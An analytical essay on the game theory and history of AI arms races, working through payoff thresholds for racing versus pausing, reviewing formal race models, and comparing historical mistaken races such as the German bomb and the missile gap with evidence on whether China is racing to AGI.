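### A test for when racing defeats itself

Suppose two countries each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. If one builds it and keeps control, that country gets W for winning and the other gets L for losing. Whichever country builds it loses control with probability q, in which case both suffer a catastrophe worth D. If both pause, each gets 0. If both build, each is equally likely to be first. L and D are negative, and |D| is D without its minus sign.

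A country that builds while its rival pauses wins with probability 1 − q and suffers the catastrophe with probability q. It does better than under a mutual pause if

(1 − q)W + qD > 0

which is the same as

q < W / (W + |D|)

Let W be 10, L be −10 and D be −90, so the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The threshold is then 10/100, or 10 per cent. The table shows what a country can expect from each outcome when the risk is below the threshold and when above it.

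| Outcome for country A | Formula | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A builds alone | (1 − q)W + qD | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD | −4.5 | −18 |
| A pauses while B builds | (1 − q)L + qD | −14 | −26 |

At 5 per cent, a country's best outcome is to build alone. It also does better by building if its rival builds, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which the best outcome is a mutual pause. Even a country with no competitor would expect to lose 10 by building.

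In both cases a race leaves the two countries worse off than a mutual pause would. But a country that builds while its rival holds back harms itself only if q is above the threshold. Critics who say racing is in nobody's interest are therefore right only if q is high enough, or D bad enough, to put q above the threshold.

A country that faces a 20 per cent risk must still judge how likely its rival is to pause. If that probability is p, pausing is worth −26(1 − p) and building is worth −10p − 18(1 − p). Pausing is better when p is above 8/18, or about 44 per cent, so the country can reasonably pause even if it thinks its rival is slightly more likely to build than not. It needs much more assurance when the risk is only just above the threshold. At a risk of 12 per cent, it should pause only if its rival is at least 81 per cent likely to pause, while at a risk of 50 per cent, an 11 per cent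 likelihood is enough.

### When the rival will build anyway

If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent and a country's rival is certain to build, the country can expect −18 if it builds too and −26 if it pauses. The risk is the same either way, and building gives the country an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Building would still be better by 8 if the catastrophe were worse. If D were −900, for example, the country could expect −180 from building and −188 from pausing.

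Soldiers hidden in one of Grace's wooden horses attack only the city that let them in, but an AI that escaped human control might not stop at a border. If a catastrophe from AI did strike only the country that built it, and the risk were 20 per cent, a country whose rival was certain to build it could expect −8 from pausing and −9 from racing, and would do better to pause. The comparison with the horses therefore makes staying out look safer than it probably is.

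The calculation in favour of racing also assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger, which critics of racing deny. Suppose that one country building at its own pace runs a 20 per cent risk, but that two countries racing each other cut enough corners to raise it to 30 per cent. Joining the race is now worth −27, which is worse than the −26 from pausing. With these payoffs, a country should refuse to race, even if its rival is certain to, when joining would raise the risk above about 29 per cent.

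Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They consider the case unrealistic, because no rival is certain to race and each country's choice affects the other's. This is a good answer for a government deciding whether to start a race, but it is less useful to one that has held back for a year and watched its rival speed up.

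The danger of war can make restraint worthwhile even when AI itself is fairly safe. At a 5 per cent risk of AI catastrophe, building alone is worth 5. That whole gain disappears if there is more than about a 5 per cent chance that the rival will respond by starting a nuclear war as bad as the AI catastrophe. This supports Katzke and Futerman, since a rival is more likely to attack if it thinks the leader's advantage will be decisive. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

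### Leaders, citizens and disagreements about risk

In the model so far, each country acts as a single person. But leaders decide whether to race, and their interests may differ from those of their citizens. A president who wins the race could gain lasting fame and power. The ageing head of an AI company may hope that the technology will cure old age in time to save him. If everyone pauses, he will die within a few decades, so he has less to lose from a catastrophe than a child does and more to gain from hurrying.

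Suppose winning is worth 40 to a leader and 10 to the citizens, with all other values the same. The leader's threshold is then about 31 per cent (40/130), while the citizens' is 10 per cent. At a risk of 20 per cent, the leader expects to gain 14 by building alone, while the citizens expect to lose 10. The leader is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, while the citizens are in a stag hunt. This is a weakness in Katzke and Futerman's argument that superintelligence presents states with a "trust dilemma" (another name for a stag hunt), because a leader may have other priorities even if the citizens want above all to survive.

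Two governments with the same values can also disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 5 per cent, it will build regardless of what its rival does. The other may put it at 20 per cent and prefer a mutual pause, but if it knows what its rival believes, it should build too. They end up in a race that both consider worse than a mutual pause. To prevent this, the more worried government would have to persuade its rival of the danger, or penalise building heavily enough to deter it.

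### What the formal models assume

Researchers have built more elaborate models of AI races, with conflicting results. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Several other models lead to a race that harms everyone in it, partly because some of them exclude the possibility that nobody builds the technology.

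Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, assume that exactly one of two countries is certain to build AGI. Each country chooses between a normal programme and a faster, less careful one. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. If both choose the same programme, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either speeds up, both pay a cost c, which represents the added risk of a catastrophe. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if

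(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is what a country gains by speeding up alone, before the cost. If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, the gain is 12. With a cost c of 8, each country should speed up whatever the other does, but with a cost of 20 the game is a stag hunt. As in the simpler model, trust can be enough only if the danger outweighs the advantage of racing alone. But restraint here only means building AGI more slowly, since neither country can prevent it.

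Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and both countries earn something from ordinary AI until then. In this version, both countries can keep developing AI carefully even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Careful development is easier to sustain if it earns more than hurried work in the meantime, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because a country that speeds up must then compete for a long time with a rival that has sped up in response. Both conditions look doubtful for AI. Companies have a commercial reason to release better models sooner, and the people who feel most pressure to race are often those who expect AGI within a few years.

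*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) formalizes the "suicide region" that the Lowy Institute commentator described. In its model, two countries decide when to launch AGI, which is more likely to be safe the longer they wait. In the strictest version, the first to launch pays the cost and takes the whole prize, but both countries suffer equally if the AI is unsafe.

Suppose that safe AGI is worth 20, that it costs 8 to build and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and that unsafe AGI would do 90 of damage to each country. The leader expects to lose 10 (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 90 − 8), and the follower expects to lose 18. Each would rather lead than follow, so both race to launch AGI that they expect to harm them. A bigger catastrophe would not change this preference, because it would harm the leader and the follower equally. Tan concludes that even a serious accident would not slow the race unless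 it led governments to change the payoffs.

The weak point is that Tan compares only leading with following. If neither country launched, neither would be damaged, and both would prefer that to losing 10. He contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. The same would hold for AGI if each country believed that the other would not launch. His result applies to countries that are sure somebody will launch, but he does not show that they should be sure.

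Tan also shows how the people most afraid of AI could have the most reason to hurry. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. If a catastrophe would do damage of 90, launching before the rival lowers the expected damage by 9, which is more than the cost of 8. The country should launch even if AGI has no other use to it, and the worse it expects a catastrophe to be, the more it gains by going first. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic reasoned in a similar way. But two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, and at least one must be wrong.

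Tan proposes changing the payoffs. If the winner had to share the prize equally, nobody would gain by being first. A government could also make the winner liable for a catastrophe. In Tan's equations, the penalty would have to be as large as the catastrophe itself if the winner takes everything. Nobody could collect that penalty if the catastrophe killed everyone, so he suggests that developers put up money in advance, though no company could put up enough to match the loss of humanity.

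In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of reaching AGI changes from positive to negative for the firm that reaches it, but the firms still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a firm that stayed out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

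Whether it helps to give firms more money and computing power depends on the same critical number of firms. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer if there are few firms, because the firms use some of them for safety, but above the critical number they make it more dangerous. A government that restricted the supply of chips could therefore make AGI less safe if there were only a few labs. The paper describes reducing the number of competitors, or running a cautious public project that encourages private firms to slow down, as more promising.

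In this model, a company can also gain by convincingly committing itself to a slower and safer programme, because its competitors should then slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Few companies can make such a commitment alone, so most have a selfish reason to ask for rules that bind everyone while they go on racing. This would explain why the heads of AI companies call for regulation while spending billions on development. But they would do the same if they wanted rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow, so their behaviour does not show that the model is right about them.

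The best-known earlier model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Emery, Park and Trager, describes and extends the model.

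Suppose a team's score is its capability minus its safety, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the higher score wins. If Team A has a capability of 0.6, Team B has 0.5, and both are completely safe, A wins with −0.4 against −0.5. B can overtake A by lowering its safety to 0.85, and A can retake the lead by lowering its own to 0.9, which gives B a reason to cut again. If A's capability were 1.6, it could be completely safe and score 0.6, more than the 0.5 B would get with no safety at all. A large enough lead removes the pressure to cut corners, as Aschenbrenner claims, but a small lead does not, and a country that wants a large lead has to race to get it.

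Armstrong and his co-authors found that if teams are hostile enough, the race becomes more dangerous as they learn about one another's capabilities, because teams that know they are nearly level know that a small cut in safety could win. Emery and colleagues show that this result depends on assuming that even the smallest lead is decisive. If luck also plays a part, a team gains less by cutting corners, and openness is often safer because teams that discover a wide gap between them compete less. This matters for any agreement that relies on inspections, since inspectors would also reveal how close the race was.

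They also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The race then becomes more dangerous, partly because teams that are behind take less care and partly because each team is tempted to rely on the others' caution.

### What racers can answer

People who favour racing can accept this arithmetic but dispute the numbers. They have a good reply if q is small, because below the threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma and assurance alone could not sustain an agreement.

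The threshold for q depends on how bad the catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. If they are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. If the catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, it is 1 per cent. Tan cites estimates of about 20 per cent from Amodei and Musk, and a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. At the 10 per cent threshold used above, Amodei and Musk would be in a stag hunt by their own estimates, while the median researcher would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

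None of these estimates comes from measurement. During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller had a similar fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to Emery and colleagues, the project's physicists showed that this was improbable, although some of them stayed worried until after the first test. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, so a government that races because it believes q is small is relying on a guess.

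Another common reply is that losing would be as bad as the catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. Suppose that L is −90, the same as D, and the risk is 20 per cent. A mutual pause is still worth 0, building alone −10, a race −50 and pausing alone −90.

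The outcomes are in the same order as before, so the game is still a stag hunt. L does not affect the threshold, because a country cannot lose to a rival that has paused. But the country now needs more assurance, and should pause only if its rival is at least 80 per cent likely to do the same, up from 44 per cent. Someone who dreads defeat this much has good reason to demand strict inspections, but still has no reason to race against a rival that has really stopped.

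The result does change if the racer means that the catastrophe would be no worse than an ordinary defeat. If L and D are both −10, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. At a risk of 20 per cent, building alone is worth 6, a race −2 and pausing alone −10, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. But few people would agree that everyone's death is only as bad as winning is good, and a government that acted on this view would risk the lives of citizens who did not share it.

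Others favour speed because they think losing would not be very bad, since the benefits of AGI would spread to everyone. If L is 5 and the risk is 5 per cent, a race is worth about 2.6 to each country, more than a mutual pause. Both countries would then want the race to go ahead, but not because either feared elimination.

Success in safety research would also weaken the reason to hold back. If researchers reduced the risk from 20 to 5 per cent in the original example, they would turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to pause would become harder to keep. But a race would do less harm, since each country could expect to lose 4.5 instead of 18.

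## Is the rival really racing?

A government seldom knows for certain whether its rival is racing, because the rival may hide its work or boast about work it has not done. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, warns that this uncertainty can lead to a mistaken race, in which one side speeds up against a rival who is not racing. He gives two main American examples, the wartime atomic bomb and the build-up of long-range missiles after 1957. In both, he argues, clever people who hated the weapon helped bring it about sooner because they thought a totalitarian enemy was ahead. He fears that people who worry about AI will do the same if they believe a dangerous rival has more than a 10 per cent chance of reaching AGI first.

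Starting a race can be reasonable even if it turns out to be a mistake. What people could have known at the time therefore matters, as does whether they changed course when they learned more.

### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years, was right to be suspicious of Germany. Within weeks of the outbreak of war, the German army drafted Werner Heisenberg and other physicists to find out whether they could make a bomb, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016).

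By 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years and more industrial capacity than Germany could spare. A review that winter found that Germany could not make one in time to affect the war, according to Mark Walker's *Hitler’s Atomic Bomb* (2024), and the army handed the project to a civilian research council. The biographical essay *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* points out that Heisenberg's meeting in June 1942 with Albert Speer, the armaments minister, only confirmed the project's low priority. Gottstein, who worked under Heisenberg after the war and defends him against many critics, rejects the story that Heisenberg sabotaged the bomb on moral grounds. The Germans gave it up because it was expensive and would come too late.

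The Americans made the opposite choice in the same months. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that German bombs might fall on the United States in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. He had seen no intelligence about the German work, but assumed that German physicists knew what he knew and had drawn the same conclusion. They did know it, but thought a bomb would be much harder to build. Compton's laboratory stood to gain from a faster programme, although there is no sign that he was pretending to be afraid.

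Heisenberg made the same argument to German officials, telling them that research had to continue because the Americans were probably working on a bomb, according to the Deutsches Museum. Compton and Heisenberg each inferred a rival's programme from what the rival was able to do, and Heisenberg happened to be right.

The two sides also had no good way to reassure each other. In September 1941 Heisenberg visited his old teacher Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen. On Gottstein's account, he wanted to ask whether the world's few nuclear physicists could agree not to build such weapons. Fearing the Gestapo, he spoke so guardedly that Bohr broke off the conversation and suspected an attempt to recruit him. A plain message might not have helped either. A reviewer of Walker's book, in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, thinks the Allies would probably have taken it for disinformation and worked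 harder.

The Allies learned the truth gradually. A 1986 biography of Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who spied for Britain, claims that in 1942 he reported the German decision. Its evidence is thin, according to *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects for an Atomic Bomb?*, a conference talk. By the end of 1943 British intelligence thought the German programme was making no progress. Its officers could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, and they saw no sign of the factories a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this conclusion while any doubt remained.

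In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he spoke of the race in the past tense. That November an American scientific team following the Allied armies into Europe concluded from captured papers that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

The American effort to build an atomic bomb was reasonable in 1942. Germany was at war with the United States and had started research on the same weapon, and nobody in Washington could check how far it had got. By mid-1944 the case was much weaker because a German bomb looked unlikely, but the project continued at full speed. The United States then used the bomb against Japan, which had no serious atomic programme.

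Einstein said several times after the war that he would not have lifted a finger if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. He probably blamed himself too much, since, as *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007) notes, the American government took a serious interest in a bomb only in 1941. Belfield thinks that without the scientists' campaign, nuclear weapons might have arrived a decade later, after Stalin's death, when countries might have found it easier to agree on controls. A delay that long seems doubtful, because physicists in several countries already understood the principle, but even two or three years would have kept the bomb out of the war.

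### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the Los Alamos laboratory in early 1944 with the British delegation. He had joined the effort to build an atomic bomb so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using one. When he saw how much work the bomb took the Americans, he began to doubt that Germany could build one. He stayed because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut", as he told an interviewer for the National Security Archive. In late 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

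Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined the bomb project because of Germany. In his 1985 account, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalled why they stayed. The most common reason they gave was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right before they debated how to use the bomb. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these troubled scientists were a minority, and that most were content to leave the decision to somebody else.

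Rotblat could not argue his case. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed the head of the British mission a dossier that accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily refuted it, but the intelligence chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official reason was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, who was in Poland.

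*The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) gives reasons to doubt that Rotblat's departure was so simple. His biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that he left partly because the British pushed him out. Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality, and the head of the British mission wanted to avoid quarrels with Groves about foreigners. Rotblat also said that Groves had told him in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, yet he stayed for another nine months. His motives may have been mixed, but hundreds of scientists had the same reason to reconsider and very few seem to have acted on it.

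One of Belfield's readers added that people who have put years into a race will find it hard to stop, even when the evidence for it has gone. Belfield agreed that stopping is probably harder than never starting. Rotblat's colleagues no longer needed to believe in a German bomb because they had found other reasons to build their own. Anyone who joins an AI lab only because of a rival could guard against this by writing down, before starting, what evidence about the rival would make them leave.

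### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, followed in October. American intelligence agencies then had to guess how many ICBMs the Soviets would build, and they revised their guesses sharply over four years.

| Date of the estimate | Soviet ICBM strength |
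|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500, at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 already in place |

Even the last figure was too high. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force, later wrote that the Soviets had four ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. Belfield dates the correction to a June 1961 estimate, but the agencies didn't cut their figures until September, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, which the State Department has since published.

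In CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates, explained why they were wrong. The agencies had good evidence of Soviet missile tests but almost none about production or deployment. They knew the Soviets could build hundreds of ICBMs and assumed they would want to. Because the Soviet Union was vast and secretive, the agencies did not treat the lack of visible launch sites as evidence that there were none. Many analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but military planners needed them.

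Satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in 1960 and provided the missing evidence. Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, examined the pictures himself in early 1961 and found no launchers, according to Military Wiki. The agencies concluded that in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were powerful but cumbersome, and wait for a better model. The Soviets had meanwhile built 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe. They were arming heavily in this period, but they were not racing to build ICBMs, the weapon Americans feared most.

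Several parties gained from the higher estimates. The Air Force wanted money for missiles and bombers, and its intelligence chief often argued for larger numbers than the other agencies did. In September 1961 he still insisted that the Soviets had about 50 ICBMs and would have 250 by mid-1963. The Army, which competed with the Air Force for money, often argued for lower numbers. John F. Kennedy attacked the Republicans over the missile gap in the 1960 election, though nobody knows how much he believed in it. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages" and won prestige from weapons he did not have.

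Ellsberg was sincere. He worked seventy-hour weeks at RAND and did not join its generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect. Belfield finds this atmosphere uncomfortably like that of the AI safety community. Ellsberg later blamed his error on his access to secret estimates, which had misled him while making him feel better informed than outsiders.

Preparing for a large Soviet force was reasonable in 1958, since an attack on unprotected American bomber bases could have destroyed most of the bombers before they took off. But the agencies had much less reason to consider such a force likely, and their error lasted three years. Belfield thinks the scare brought forward American ICBMs by about five years. He exaggerates the scare's part in their invention, because the United States had given its ICBM programme the highest national priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik.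 The scare had more effect on the number of missiles, and the build-up continued after the gap had disappeared. McNamara said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal.

The missile gap was the second such mistake in a few years. Between 1954 and 1957, the United States estimated that the Soviets had hundreds of long-range bombers, and it built a fleet of more than 2,500. Belfield reports that the Soviets had only 30 bombers of the main type in 1956 and never made more than 93.

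### Rivals who raced unseen

Americans made the opposite mistake about the Soviet atomic bomb. Groves expected the Soviets to need as long as twenty years, partly because he thought they lacked uranium. On 20 September 1949 the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. The Soviets had already tested one on 29 August, and an American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from the test.

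Unlike the Germans, the Soviets were racing. They had begun a small project during the war, and after Hiroshima Stalin turned it into a crash programme. Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist, was one of the scientists who helped to start the project. In 1942 he noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. He was right, and Belfield recommends this kind of check to people who want to know whether a rival lab has begun a secret AI project. One weakness of the check is that scientists may stop publishing in wartime for many other reasons.

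The United States did not expect the Soviet Union to test an atomic bomb as early as 1949, but this error did less harm than it might have. The United States had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union, so the surprise did not leave it defenceless. But the shock pushed Truman towards the hydrogen bomb, and his government might have debated that decision more calmly if it had expected the test.

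The Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme in the mistaken belief that it was racing the United States, which had already given up its own. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat, so they secretly built their programme into the largest in history.

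American deception may have contributed. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that the FBI used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States still had a secret germ weapons programme, hoping they would waste money copying it. The evidence is incomplete. Belfield gives a domestic cause, which is that Soviet officials and institutes whose careers depended on the programme could lobby for it and shape what leaders believed about the threat.

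The Americans underestimated what the Soviets were doing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected a violation, but they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. By then the programme had employed tens of thousands of people. The underestimate did not lead to an attack on the United States, but it could have been catastrophic if there had been a worse leak or a war.

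In the 1970s Albert Wohlstetter, a leading strategist at RAND in Ellsberg's time, compared official American forecasts from the 1960s with the missiles the Soviets later built. The forecasters had overestimated Soviet ICBMs before 1961, but then underestimated them for most of the decade.

### The cost of each mistake

One of Belfield's readers thought his argument relied on hindsight, because in 1942 a Nazi monopoly on the bomb was a real possibility and a government has to weigh how bad that would be. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to begin. Another reader objected that he had chosen two cases that supported him and said little about those that did not. He replied that he only wanted people to remember that a mistaken race can happen, and had not tried to show which mistake is more common. He expects exaggeration to be more common, because frightened people assume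 the worst and military industries profit from it, but nobody seems to have counted the cases.

Even if exaggeration is more common, it may be the cheaper mistake. Let p be the probability that the rival is racing. Let M be the cost of a mistaken race, and C the cost of holding back while the rival races, each compared with what the country would have had if it had known the truth. Racing costs M if the rival is not racing, so its expected cost is (1 − p)M. Holding back has an expected cost of pC. Racing is better if

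p > M / (M + C)

If the loss from racing needlessly (M) is 10 and the loss from holding back while the rival races (C) is 90, a government should race when it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is above 10 per cent. At 50 per cent it should race, because the expected loss is 5 rather than 45. At 2 per cent it should hold back, because the expected loss is 1.8 rather than 9.8. Racing could therefore be the right choice even if it proved unnecessary nearly nine times out of ten, provided that being caught out is bad enough.

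The same numbers can be used to work out what intelligence is worth. At a probability of 10 per cent, both choices have an expected loss of 9, and a government that could learn the truth would avoid all of it. At 2 per cent it would avoid a loss of only 1.8. A government should therefore spend most on intelligence when the choice is close, and it can change its mind as it learns more. Groves came close to treating C as infinite, and a government that reasons this way will never find a probability low enough to stop.

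The formula also leaves out a race's effect on the rival, and that effect makes M larger than it looks. The atomic bomb that Americans built for fear of Hitler turned Stalin's small project into a large one. A mistaken race can thus create the rival its supporters had imagined. For AGI, M also includes the added risk of losing control of the technology. If that makes a mistaken race as bad as being caught out, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, and a government would need to think its rival was more likely than not to be racing before it joined in.

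### Is China racing to AGI?

China is certainly competing with the United States in AI. An article cited in the collection edited by Kreps and colleagues counts five separate AI races between the two countries. But the argument for racing to AGI depends on the more specific claim that China is making an all-out effort to build it first. A country could want the best factories, weapons and chatbots without making that effort.

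China's published national plans are mainly about using AI. The "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025, aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It covers science, industry, health care and public services, and does not set AGI as a goal. But the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to "general artificial intelligence" in April 2023, and the city of Beijing published measures to promote it soon afterwards. The Chinese phrase is the usual translation of AGI, though officials sometimes seem to mean only AI with many uses.

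Belfield suggested that spending could reveal a race, and took the Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4 per cent of American output as a guide. Bank of America estimated in June 2025 that China's capital spending on AI would be 600 to 700 billion yuan that year ($84 to $98 billion), more than half of it from government. This is a little over 0.4 per cent of China's output, but the money pays for all kinds of AI, and by the same measure the United States would be running several Manhattan Projects at once. Alphabet's capital spending alone was about as large as the estimate for all of China that year. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors, promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud computing and AI over three years.

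The evidence from chips is harder to interpret. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training AI. In 2025, when Washington allowed Nvidia to sell some weaker ones, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying them. If China's government expected AGI within two or three years and thought coming second would be disastrous, it would probably have taken every useful chip it could get. But if it were preparing for a longer contest, it might turn them down so that its own chipmakers had customers. Its response is therefore good evidence that it is not rushing to build AGI within a few years, but only weak evidence against an ambition to lead eventually.

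The heads of Chinese labs talk about AGI more freely than their government does. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal and that the company was short of chips, not money. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in 2025 that his company's first aim was AGI, and later that year described a path beyond it to superintelligence. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a meeting in Beijing in January 2026 that a Chinese company had at most a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years. He said that serving customers took up most of his computing power, while the American labs could devote far more to research. Tang Jie of Zhipu, another Chinese lab, told the same meeting that the gap with America might be widening.

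These remarks suggest that some Chinese companies want AGI but lack the means to race for it. The speakers may also have wanted to persuade their audience that they needed more chips. Compton had a similar motive when he wrote his memo, but the fear he described was real.

Flyorov's test gives a mixed result. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish detailed papers and release models that anyone can download, rather than going quiet. In 2025, however, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The government clearly values what these researchers know, but that doesn't show it is running a secret AGI project.

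Analysts disagree about whether China is racing towards AGI. One member of the US commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI said that it was. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the commission's long report offered hardly any evidence for this, and Rendall and colleagues share his doubts. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that China does want AGI, but that Americans look for it in the wrong place. They describe state-backed work in Wuhan on AI that learns from the physical world and from models of the brain, and warn that people who watch only chatbots could miss it.

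At most, this evidence supports the view that several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, with encouragement from a state that seems to care more about wide use of AI and self-sufficiency. It does not show a national sprint to AGI. Confidence should be limited, because the Soviet germ weapons programme hid behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation for more than fifteen years, and AI training may be harder to detect than missile launchers were. A data centre that serves shoppers by day can train a new model at night, and satellite images don't show what its computers are calculating.

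Many Americans cite the progress of Chinese models as proof of a race. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. This is much stronger evidence of what Chinese labs can do than of what their government intends. American analysts made the same leap from capability to intent in 1957, when they saw that Soviet missiles flew well and concluded that hundreds would follow.

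### Who gains from talk of a race

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, thinks that talk of a race persists largely because it is useful. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead in AI. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI, but it did not become law. Its supporters had warned that without the ban the country would lose to China.

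*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, challenges the claim that the United States and China are already racing to superintelligence. In 2018, he and a colleague had warned that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it discourages caution and makes the other side look like an enemy. American companies that cite China to get lighter rules may give Chinese officials a reason to think America is racing.

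The companies all start from the premise that China is a serious rival, and each draws the conclusion that suits its business. In the same 2025 submission, OpenAI asked for the right to train its models on copyrighted work, arguing that the race would be effectively over if Chinese developers had such data and Americans did not. Nvidia, which sells chips, has argued that America will keep its lead if China depends on American technology, so Washington should allow more chip sales to China. Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese labs, has argued for stricter limits on those sales.

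But a self-serving claim can also be true. Compton's laboratory gained from the fear of a German bomb, and in 1942 that fear was reasonable. The US Air Force benefited from the fear of a missile gap, but it was right that unprotected bombers were vulnerable. An interested party's claim deserves a closer check, which has to examine the rival itself. Abiri teaches at Peking University, so a suspicious reader could also question his motives, but they don't affect the size of the performance gap.

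The claim that rivalry justifies deregulation is easier to attack than the claim that the rivalry exists. Abiri argues that rules improve safety while sacrificing little speed, because competitors would close any lead gained by dropping them within months. This is persuasive if AI continues to spread as quickly as it has, but less so if AI begins to improve itself fast enough for a few months to matter. He also claims that clear rules often help companies and attract investment, but AI investment has so far gone mostly to the United States, which has no comprehensive national AI law.

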